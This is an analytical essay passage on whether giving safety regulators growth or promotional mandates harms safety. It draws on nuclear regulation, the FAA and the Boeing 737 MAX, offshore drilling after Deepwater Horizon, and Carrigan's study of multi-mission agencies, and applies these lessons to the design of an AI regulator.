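After an accident, investigators look for what was wrong with the regulator, and they can easily point to a structure that places it close to the industry's promoters. Nobody holds an inquiry into a regulator with the same structure if the plants it oversees have run safely for forty years. Suppose that twenty countries have nuclear plants, ten of them have regulators close to the promoters, and two of those ten have a serious accident. Investigators would blame the structure in both cases. But if two of the ten countries with separate regulators also had serious accidents, the accident rate would be the same under both structures.

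Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?*, notes that Japan's debate after Fukushima closely resembled the American one of the 1970s, and that the remedies were similar. He cautions that such reforms show what policymakers believed, or at least what they thought would calm the public, but not what caused the failure. The Cato Institute's review of his book adds that a reorganised agency may do no better than the old one.

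A comparison of the United States and Japan seems to favour separation. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) reports that the NRC adopted a rule on station blackouts in July 1988. NISA was still excusing operators from planning for one after that. But the AESJ also links the American rules to near-blackouts at US plants, from causes including hurricanes and tornadoes. Those incidents might have prompted a less independent regulator to act too.

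The cases show how a regulator's judgement can go wrong, but not how often this happens or how much danger it adds. Vance gave the reactor programme as his reason for granting the Detroit permit early, and the AEC cut safety research to pay for a reactor it wanted to develop. Both episodes show directly, without relying on an accident as evidence, that a promotional mandate can displace safety work. The evidence from Japan is less direct, because NISA had no promotional mandate and had several other reasons to be lenient with TEPCO.

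### The cost of plants that nobody builds

Inquiries also miss the harm a regulator does by being too cautious. If it blocks a safe reactor and a coal plant runs instead, the air pollution will kill some people, but no one will trace their deaths to the regulator. Its head would be blamed for an accident but not for blocking a safe reactor.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. According to the order, between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but the NRC has since authorised only a fraction of that number, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order says the agency tried to protect Americans from the remotest risks while ignoring the harm its caution did. It also accuses the NRC of drawing out reviews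 because it charges applicants by the hour.

The argument has force even for someone who cares only about saving lives. Suppose a new safety rule delays a plant by a year, during which a coal plant runs in its place and kills 50 people through pollution. The rule lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people by one in 100,000. That saves 0.1 lives a year on average, or six over 60 years of operation, so the rule costs far more lives than it saves. (These numbers are invented.)

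If the rule lowers the yearly chance by one in 1,000 instead, it saves ten lives a year and makes up for the delay in five years. The answer depends on a small probability that nobody can observe directly, and people who want the plant have a reason to believe the figure that favours building it. NAIIC found that TEPCO had used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was too unlikely to need defences. A safety-only regulator has the opposite bias, because it will take the blame for an accident. Which error is worse depends on how bad an accident could be, so there is more reason to accept delay for a technology whose worst case is much worse than a coal plant's.

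The order's figures also don't show that the NRC's safety mandate stopped construction. The mandate did not change in 1978, as the NRC had been licensing reactors since 1975. And if only two of the reactors it authorised after 1978 have entered operation, permission can't have been the only obstacle. In 2017, for example, two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of reactors that the NRC had already licensed, after costs ran far over budget. The AEC's record suggests that reviews may also be slow because a regulator has too few staff to keep up with applications.

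The order also blames the NRC for assuming that harm is proportional to radiation dose and that no dose is entirely safe. That caution predates the NRC. According to Walker and Wellock, a committee of American radiation experts stopped using the term "tolerance dose" in 1946 because no amount of radiation was certifiably safe. The scientific dispute is real, but removing the NRC's economic or safety duties would not settle it.

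A legislature could act on the point about coal by telling the regulator to count deaths from the power source that would run in a reactor's place. That would broaden the regulator's idea of safety without giving it a stake in the industry or a reason to want any particular company to succeed.

### The NRC's new mission

Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to change its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC can still impose any limit that safety requires, so the new wording is closest to a secondary objective, although much depends on who decides which limits are necessary.

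The 2025 order cites the Act as its authority and states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", but the passage it quotes from the Act doesn't mention facilitating anything. The order also requires the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power, which is a have-regard duty. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy", which sounds like two equal objectives. An executive order can't amend a statute, and this one is to be carried out consistently with existing law, so the legal duty to protect the public remains, although NRC officials now know what the president wants from them.

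The order's practical instructions matter more than its mission statement. The NRC must decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. These deadlines should be extended only if the applicant is at fault, so an unexpected safety question would not extend them. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect, so a late decision costs the agency money. In the multitask model, rewarding speed like this draws effort away from safety. Reformers could reply that uncapped hourly fees rewarded delay, so the cap removes one distortion even if it adds another. The order also calls for staff cuts, though it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

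Two of the order's provisions undo parts of the earlier reforms. In 1957, after the Detroit permit, Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in law and required it to publish its reports on licensing cases. The order cuts the committee to its legal minimum and limits its licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The order also creates a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested, and the NRC may not revisit risks that those departments have addressed. This avoids duplicated work, and a good test is good evidence whoever runs it. But the Department of Energy took over the AEC's development work, so the NRC would be relying on a promoter's judgement of safety, a practice that the 1974 Act had largely ended.

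In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners and its former chairman. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was given no cause. However the courts rule on such dismissals, the remaining commissioners have learned that a fixed term may not protect them if they resist the president's policies.

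The agency has also given the reform high priority. During the lapse in government funding in autumn 2025, the NRC said on its website that it had stopped normal operations but would continue critical health and safety work and "essential progress" on activities including those in the order. By June 2026, Clark (2026) had described the order in *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC* as the most sweeping reform of the commission in a generation. The order gives the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. Licensing times should show within a few years whether the new rules have made the NRC faster, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether the rules have made one more likely.

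## Did double mandates cause the failures in aviation and offshore drilling?

As in nuclear power, the United States gave its safety regulators for aviation and offshore drilling a stake in the growth of the industries they oversaw. It changed each arrangement after a fatal accident. Congress deleted the aviation regulator's promotional goal from the law but kept the agency whole. The government split the offshore drilling regulator into three agencies, then merged two of them in 2026.

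### The FAA loses its promotional mandate

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate air commerce so as to promote both its development and its safety, and to encourage civil aeronautics. This promotional mandate lasted until 1996. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades that May, critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* In June, Secretary of Transportation Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency a single primary mission, "safety and only safety". Congress responded in October with the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which has a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate".

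Senators did not quite agree on how they were changing the FAA's mission. In the Congressional Record (1996) for 3 October, Senator Snowe, who had introduced a bill to carry out Peña's request, said safety would now be the FAA's sole mission. Senator Hollings called it the primary mission, which allows for others. Senator Kerry described an agency that ensured safety and also oversaw the development of the country's airports, and the same Act authorised $2.28 billion of airport funding for the following year. Some of that money was for safety improvements, so it hardly amounted to promoting airlines. But the FAA still had development work to do, and it still dealt with an industry it had spent 38 years encouraging.

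### Boeing's employees and the FAA's managers

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, more than twenty years after losing its promotional mandate. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 more.

Both crashes involved a faulty sensor and software called MCAS. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines and their position made it less stable in certain conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep control.

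The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to treat its finding of regulatory capture with caution, although much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and surveys.

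The FAA delegates some of its checks on new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who confirm on its behalf that systems and designs meet its requirements. These employees are called authorised representatives. Those at Boeing are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The next year, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed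 to the plan. In 2016, a representative asked colleagues at Boeing whether pilots could handle repeated activations of MCAS, and what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. Boeing never properly dealt with these concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA about them.

The committee acknowledges that not all of this broke the rules. For example, no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result. Some representatives may also have been afraid to speak up. When Boeing surveyed the representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

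The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for a different aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. Many thought their senior leaders cared too much about "the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". The answers may have been harsher because the staff had just watched a year of hearings and bad press, but the complaint about senior leaders resembles one that someone might have made about the FAA's old mandate to promote aviation.

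The FAA also still considered cost in some of its detailed decisions. Since 1982, newly certified aircraft have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing asked for an exception for the 737 MAX, arguing that installing the system would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted it. The committee thinks the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

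Removing a goal from a statute therefore doesn't necessarily end the pressure behind it. Boeing was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, so it had strong reasons to press the FAA for quick and cheap certification whether or not the law told the agency to promote aviation. FAA managers who had learned to accommodate Boeing could keep doing so without that legal duty.

The 1996 change may still have helped. The committee notes that aviation safety improved significantly over the two decades before the crashes. Some of that improvement might be due to the clearer mandate, but technology and training changed too, so there is no way to tell how much. The 737 MAX might also have crashed under a regulator whose only goal was safety. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the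 pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. A stronger commitment to safety would not have given them that information, although it might have led them to ask more questions.

The FAA still has a mandate to promote commercial spaceflight. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the Secretary of Transportation must "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial space launches, and the FAA carries out this duty while also licensing the launches. Some members of Congress have raised concerns about this combination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. Yet in one recent dispute the FAA was more willing to regulate than Congress was, despite its promotional mandate. Congress extended to 2028 a "learning period" that limits the FAA's power to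 write safety rules for commercial human spaceflight, although the FAA had maintained that no extension was necessary and that it was ready to start moving towards regulation.

### One agency for leasing, revenue and inspection

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased federal seabed to oil and gas companies, collected revenue from what they produced, and regulated the safety of their drilling. An official concerned only with revenue would want companies to lease more seabed and start production quickly, but a careful safety inspector would sometimes have to stop them.

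Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance collecting royalties with its scientific work. Politicians and the government's auditors welcomed the new agency, according to the Cato Institute. The MMS was later accused of having too many missions, the same problem it was created to fix at the Geological Survey.

Its reputation was already poor before the disaster. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) recounts a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which said that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated. The report is good evidence of misconduct but not of harm from a double mandate, since officials can get too close to an industry even when their agency has only one job.

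In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. About a month after the spill began, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that his department would split up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". An independent commission later concluded that putting leasing and safety regulation in one agency had created dangerous conflicts of interest, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by NRDC, an environmental group that campaigns on offshore drilling.

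The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010. A year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. This was a weaker separation than Congress had imposed on nuclear power in 1974, because all three bodies stayed in the department, under a secretary who was still responsible for both selling leases and inspecting rigs.

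### Carrigan's case against the usual explanation

Carrigan studied the MMS in depth and disputes that its combination of functions explains the failure. He accepts that regulators with other functions perform worse on average, but argues that combining functions is sometimes still better than separating them.

Two goals can conflict even when the people pursuing them need to coordinate closely. Suppose an official evaluating a piece of seabed for leasing learns that the rock contains gas at unusually high pressure. The engineer who later reviews the well's design needs to know this, and is more likely to hear it from a colleague than from someone at another agency. The offshore companies' trade association also told AP that two agencies with overlapping responsibilities can make inconsistent decisions and delay projects.

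An agency can also keep conflicting groups apart internally. Carrigan looked at how the MMS divided its staff between Colorado and Louisiana, and at whether the budgets of its revenue and offshore programmes changed together. If revenue collectors work in a different state from the rig inspectors and report to different managers, revenue targets have few ways to influence an inspection. But separation also makes coordination harder, so the agency may lose some of the benefit of having both groups.

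Carrigan's alternative explanation gives more weight to politics. He argues that outside preferences, such as those of Congress and the public, help set an agency's priorities, and that changes in the industry can ease or worsen the tension between the agency's goals. To trace these preferences for the MMS, he collected the subjects of the congressional hearings where its staff testified between 1982 and 2009, and polls on whether Americans preferred environmental protection or economic growth.

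In the Cato Institute's account, Congress nearly abolished the MMS a little over a decade after it opened. Congress also wanted more domestic oil, and in 1995 it passed the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act. The MMS then had a mission to increase leasing and raise revenue, and that revenue helped secure its future. Revenue kept rising, and Congress and the industry were satisfied until 2010.

The timing gives Carrigan some support. The MMS had much the same combination of jobs from 1982 until 2010, so the combination alone can't explain why the disaster happened when it did. The industry's move into deeper water and the political pressure for production are better candidates because they changed. But this is weak evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that combining the jobs had doubled the yearly chance of a major blowout from 2% to 4%. The agency would still have had a 32% chance of going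 28 years without one, compared with 57% if the jobs had been separate. So the lack of a major blowout before 2010 doesn't rule out that combining the jobs made drilling considerably more dangerous.

The political explanation, offered as an alternative to the double mandate, also depends partly on that mandate. Congress could reward the MMS for bringing in money only because that was one of the agency's jobs. An agency responsible only for safety would have had no revenue to offer in exchange for its survival. In multitask theory's terms, Congress was the principal rewarding the measurable task, and the mandate gave that task to the same agency that was responsible for safety. Carrigan may well be right that revenue collectors had little influence on inspectors, but pressure from Congress could still have reached the inspectors through the agency's leaders, who had to keep Congress happy.

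Carrigan's point about internal separation also applies better to revenue than to leasing. The MMS's offshore energy programme handled both leasing and safety regulation, so the officials responsible for expanding drilling were closer to the inspectors than the revenue collectors were. According to NRDC, the independent commission worried about leasing and safety in particular. Someone could accept Carrigan's whole argument about revenue and still want to separate leasing from safety regulation.

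### Two of the pieces rejoin

The Interior Department has since put leasing and safety back in one agency. It announced the merger of the two bureaux in April 2026, and on 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that created the Marine Minerals Administration. Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* explains that revenue collection stays in its separate office. The new agency therefore has two of the old MMS's three jobs, the same two that the commission reportedly objected to combining.

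The Interior Department argues in its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that the two bureaux had overlapping workforces, duplicate managers and separate computer systems, although their offices were often in the same places. It expects the merger to strengthen safety and help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It has kept the safety rules it introduced after 2010, such as stronger standards for blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency.

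The department also argues that company failures, not the structure of the MMS, were the main causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. That is probably true of the explosion itself, but the structure may still have mattered, because a regulator's job is to catch companies' failures before they kill someone. BP and its contractors could have caused the blowout while a regulator with conflicting goals missed chances to prevent it, just as Boeing designed MCAS and the FAA approved the aircraft.

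*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight. Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed the order (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The new agency's director has nine months from 10 July to settle its structure, including the "clear internal lines of authority" for safety that the order requires. Those lines could preserve much of the separation between leasing and safety if the head of inspections can stop a project without permission from the officials who leased out the site.

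The record of the separate bureaux is a poor way to judge the merger, because the government tightened the safety rules in the same period as it split the MMS. The new rules could explain any fall in blowouts. Even if blowouts did not become rarer, the split might have prevented something worse.

### How the failures compare

In theory, a double mandate does harm by dividing a regulator's effort. The evidence for this is less direct in aviation and offshore drilling than at the Atomic Energy Commission, which took money from safety research to pay for a reactor. The FAA had no mandate to promote aviation when it certified the 737 MAX, so if its managers gave too much weight to Boeing's interests, they did so without such a mandate. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, did have competing jobs, but the better-documented pressure on it came from Congress.

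The FAA's dependence on Boeing's expertise explains more of its failure than its double mandate does. Boeing knew how MCAS behaved, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees for that information. In the 2020 survey, 43% of the FAA staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. The evidence is weaker for the MMS, but the department's decision to require independent third-party checks after 2010 suggests that it no longer considered the companies' assurances sufficient. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models would be just as dependent, even if safety were its only legal goal. It would need the power to demand test results and enough experts of its own to notice when something was missing.

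A shortage of staff can make that dependence worse. If the FAA had more engineers, it could delegate less and check more of Boeing's work itself. The Interior Department lists expanded inspection capacity among the reforms it made after Deepwater Horizon, so it evidently thought the MMS had too little. The department says its inspectors now make more than 12,000 inspections a year of nearly 1,300 offshore structures. But more inspectors would help only if their managers supported them when they found a problem. FAA managers, for example, overruled the agency's own experts on lightning protection after they had found one.

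Political demand for output was much stronger in offshore drilling than in the certification of the 737 MAX, where the House committee traced the pressure mostly to Boeing. That demand continues, and a law now requires the government to hold 30 oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf (Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Two separate bureaux would also have been subject to that law, but the head of the safety bureau would not have been in charge of the sales.

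## Do agencies with several missions perform worse in general?

Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies and found that regulators with other jobs were worse on average at meeting their goals. His comparison includes agencies that never made the news. Investigators studied the regulators behind Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon because those regulators had failed, so those cases alone can't show whether having several missions usually does harm. Carrigan, who doubts the usual account of the Minerals Management Service, made the comparison as part of the same project, a 2012 dissertation that became a book in 2017.

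### Scores for 144 agencies

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded almost every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Carrigan used only the results section, which scored each programme from 0 to 100 on how far it had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them and averaged each agency's scores, weighting them by spending. He counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

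| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored 9 points lower on average than the others, which averaged 56.9. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for budgets and political leanings, and it was still 9.5 when he compared agencies within the same department. The comparison within departments rules out some explanations, such as one badly led department having many mixed agencies. But his data cover about fifty departments and independent bodies, so many have only one or two agencies to compare.

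For an AI regulator, the most useful comparison is between the regulatory programmes of mixed agencies, which averaged 49.0, and the agencies that only regulate. That gap is 14 points. It depends on just 11 agencies, though, and its standard error, worked out from Carrigan's figures, is about 7 points. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. (The Cato Institute's review of the book says mixed agencies scored 32% lower than pure regulators. On the dissertation's figures they scored 24% lower, and 32% is how far the pure regulators were ahead.)

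Mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other work (48.2). If a second goal mainly drew effort away from regulation, their regulatory score should have been lower. Carrigan takes this as evidence that such agencies do not sacrifice regulation to their other jobs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the averages could also match if half the mixed agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected everything else. They could also match if having several missions reduced an agency's total effort, as Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole predicted.

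Having several missions doesn't seem to be enough to make an agency perform worse. Carrigan ran the same test on agencies that combined other types of programme, including grants, loans and research, with different work. Of the six types, only services that federal employees deliver directly to the public were associated with significantly lower scores.

### Helping and restraining the same firms

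*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same target. An agency that inspects mines and lends money to farmers doesn't have this conflict, but one that inspects mines and lends money to mining companies has to help the same firms it may need to shut down.

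Carrigan proposes that uncertainty among staff helps explain the poorer performance. He found that employees in agencies with these conflicts are generally less sure how their work connects to the agency's goals and priorities. He gives the example of the Social Security Administration, which began evaluating disability claims in the late 1970s. Its staff were used to advocating for the people they served, and having to judge those people's claims nearly tore apart an agency that had worked well.

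An official at an AI regulator might spend the spring persuading a developer to build a data centre, then receive an ambiguous test result from the same developer in the autumn. Asking for more tests would serve the official's safety role but conflict with the role of attracting investment. Even an official with no sympathy for the company would face this conflict. They could guess which goal the agency puts first or pass the decision to a superior, and a colleague with the same evidence might guess differently.

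Carrigan's dissertation gives a rough idea of how much this uncertainty matters. He used two government surveys of federal employees, from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 210,000 responses. In mixed agencies, 29.1% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32.3% elsewhere. An agency where the share who strongly agreed was 7 percentage points higher also had a performance score about 4 points higher.

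But when Carrigan took staff clarity into account, the gap between mixed and other agencies shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2. Staff uncertainty, as he measured it, explains about a seventh of the gap. When he compared agencies within departments, it explained almost none.

The survey question may not detect the problem. Someone in a body with two conflicting goals can strongly agree because they know how a licence affects each goal, without knowing which should take priority. Carrigan got similar results with a broader measure that included whether managers communicate the organisation's goals, but that measure doesn't cover conflict between goals either. Regulators may also have vaguer goals to begin with. Carrigan cites Chun and Rainey, who examined agencies' mission and goal statements and found more ambiguity among regulators.

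### How far to trust the scores

Federal agencies set their own goals, subject to OMB's approval and consultation with outsiders, so some may meet more of their goals because they set easier ones. A safety regulator could also complete every inspection it had planned and still miss the fault that causes a disaster. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that a regulator might score well while efficiently raising prices or protecting established firms from competition.

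The grading was also partly subjective. In *Performance Budgeting*, the government's auditors found that vague terms in the questionnaire had contributed to inconsistent answers, and that missing data limited the assessments. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government warned that even well-run programmes with good results might not get a good rating unless their staff worked hard to master the questionnaire. If mixed agencies were worse at completing it, some of the 9 points would reflect that rather than worse performance.

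Carrigan also found that the Bush administration's OMB gave higher scores to conservative agencies. A difference in political leaning like that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the whole gap between mixed agencies and the rest. He adjusted for this using experts' ratings of each agency's politics, but if politics could affect the scores that much, unmeasured factors might have affected them too.

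Carrigan correctly replies that random errors in the scores would make a gap harder to detect, not create one. A false gap would need something that lowered the scores of mixed agencies in particular, most plausibly that politicians give them harder problems. The old Immigration and Naturalization Service, for example, had to keep illegal immigrants out while letting foreign farm workers in, which would be hard whether one agency did it or several.

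As an invented example, suppose a hard problem lowers any agency's score by 20 points. If 70% of agencies with several missions had hard problems and only 25% of other agencies did, those with several missions would score 9 points lower on average, even if having several missions did no harm. Comparing agencies within the same department reduces the risk of this bias but doesn't remove it, because the difficulty of problems varies within departments too.

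Carrigan thinks his estimate may also be biased downward. If politicians break up the mixed agencies that perform worst, the remaining ones make mixing look less harmful than it is. He can't say how large either bias is, so the actual harm from mixing could be more or less than 9.5 points.

### When the neglected goal is the new one

Giving a safety regulator a growth duty might barely affect safety because the regulator would largely ignore it. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies neglect secondary goals that interfere with their main job and are hard for outsiders to measure. His main example is the US Forest Service, which Congress set up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 also required it to look after wildlife, recreation and scenery.

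Logging on Forest Service land nevertheless kept increasing through the late 1970s and the 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that cutting old forest threatened the spotted owl, the agency was slow to collect information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it focused heavily on timber.

Biber gives several reasons why an agency sticks to its old mission like this. It can't pay as well as private employers, so it attracts people who care about its mission, and its existing staff joined for the old one. It hires from one profession, whose habits persist after the law changes. It also has little reason to pay for measuring progress on a goal it doesn't care about, and measurement can be expensive. One researcher estimated in the 1980s that tracking one bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year.

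By this account, an established safety regulator would neglect growth, since that goal is newer and the staff joined to work on safety. But timber in the Forest Service was one of the original goals, was easier to measure than scenery or wildlife, and had the support of President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the budget. A safety regulator's original goal is hard to measure, and growth may have powerful supporters. The Forest Service case doesn't show which goal would win in such an agency, because timber had all three advantages.

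Another of Biber's examples suggests that ease of measurement matters a good deal. The FBI long neglected drug distribution and organised crime in favour of bank robberies and kidnappings, mainly because these were easier to investigate and prosecute and carried less risk of scandal. An AI regulator would also be more likely to neglect growth if a government added that duty after ten years of safety work than if the regulator had both goals from its first day.

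Even when the law ranks an agency's goals, the agency still decides much of how to balance them. Biber points out that US law allows recreation on wildlife refuges only if it is "compatible" with their purpose. The law defines this as recreation that won't materially interfere with that purpose in the "sound professional judgment" of the Fish and Wildlife Service's director. Conservation comes first, but the director still decides how many visitors are too many. The head of an AI regulator with a secondary growth objective would face a similar decision, and successive heads might range from allowing almost nothing to allowing almost anything.

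### The case for keeping the jobs together

Carrigan doesn't conclude from his figures that governments should split every mixed agency. The scores compare mixed agencies with agencies that do different work, so they don't show how two separate bodies would have handled the same jobs. If those jobs depended on each other, both bodies might have done worse than the single agency.

In Carrigan's formal model, from *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), combining missions makes priorities less clear but can be worthwhile if the tasks behind the missions need coordination.

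The US Federal Reserve, for example, both sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crisis, a House committee considered whether it should do both. At a hearing in March 2010, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker argued that the Fed's knowledge and expertise made it uniquely able to oversee large banks. Supporters also said that supervision gave the Fed data for setting monetary policy, and that in a crisis it could make better decisions about emergency loans because it already knew the banks.

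Opponents replied that several large banks had failed under the Federal Reserve's supervision. They worried that its focus on monetary policy left too little attention for the banks, and that it might even set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep bank supervision but created a vice chairman responsible for that work. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own head, appointed by the president.

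Bernanke was defending his own agency's powers, but his argument about information is serious and applies to AI to some extent. Officials who help a developer find land and electricity for a data centre may learn about its plans for a much larger model before anyone else in government, and safety staff would want to know about those plans. A safety regulator could get the same facts by demanding them, if it had the legal power. Companies might volunteer more to a body that was helping them, but they might volunteer less if that body could also refuse them a licence.

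The Federal Reserve's supporters mostly claimed that regulating banks improved its other work. Supporters of an economic mandate for an AI regulator have to show the reverse, that promoting the industry makes the regulator better at safety. Promotion might do that if it gives the regulator early knowledge of a developer's plans, but announcing investments probably wouldn't help.

A single body also has to answer for both the safety and the economic effects of its decisions. A regulator responsible only for safety can ask for ten more weeks of tests even if they would hardly reduce the risk, because nobody will blame it for delaying medical software, while a separate growth agency can call for immediate release without being blamed for a cyberattack. This accountability is the best reason to combine the two jobs, but it works only if outsiders hold the body responsible for both results, and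 safety is much harder to see than economic growth.

Separate agencies can also duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Carrigan and Poole count reduced duplication among the benefits of combining missions. Biber discusses laws that give one agency power over another's decisions, such as the Endangered Species Act. Federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their actions don't drive a species to extinction, and outsiders can sue to enforce this. Biber thinks such checks can protect a neglected goal better than advice alone, but that the costs of litigation might outweigh the benefits. Two AI agencies with conflicting instructions could spend years in similar disputes.

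### Does legal independence improve results?

Most research on regulators' independence examines whether legal protection leads to independence in practice, not whether independent regulators perform better. Hanretty and Koop found a modest link between legal protection and independence in practice, but they didn't measure performance, so a long-serving head who never stopped a dangerous product would still have counted as independent.

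Carrigan and Poole explain why researchers know much more about central banks. Inflation and, to a lesser extent, unemployment clearly measure how well a central bank is doing. Researchers can also tell whether it resists political pressure in practice by looking at how much of the government's debt it finances. A safety regulator has no comparable measures, and political pressure on a licensing decision may leave no record.

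Carrigan and Poole also report that agencies headed by career officials tend to perform better overall than those headed by political appointees, which follow politicians' wishes more closely. This gives some support to keeping ministers at a distance. But they attribute the better performance to career officials' knowledge of the policy and the organisation, so a government that appointed an inexperienced outsider and left that person alone might not get the same benefit.

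None of this research examines an agency's legal independence and its missions together. Hanretty and Koop's measure of independence leaves out the agency's purpose, and Carrigan's regressions leave out its legal protection. Neither study can therefore show whether a regulator copes better with a growth duty when ministers can't dismiss its head.

### What carries over to AI

Carrigan classifies agencies by the programmes they run, and most economic mandates require less than running a programme. If an AI regulator had a legal duty to consider growth but ran only regulatory programmes, he would count it as an agency that only regulates. His figures are therefore very weak evidence about the effects of have-regard duties or secondary objectives. They are more relevant to a promotional mandate, under which the regulator might give grants to developers, help them find sites for data centres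 and also decide whether they may release their models.

Even then, the evidence is a good reason for caution, but we can't use it to estimate how much safety would suffer. The agencies are all American, the scores are nearly twenty years old, and many of the mixed agencies' other programmes had nothing to do with promoting an industry. An AI regulator might do worse than the average mixed agency, because it would deal with a few very large companies and any support would probably go to the companies it had to restrain. It might do better if its staff had a clear rule about which job came first.

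I think the 2018 finding about targets is the most useful part of this research for designing an AI regulator, because it distinguishes between kinds of growth work that a statute might treat as the same. Subsidising a frontier developer's data centre would create the conflict Carrigan describes. Publishing free testing software, or training small manufacturers to use AI models safely, would put much less pressure on the regulator when it decides on the developer's licence.

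## What have growth and public-interest duties done to British regulators?

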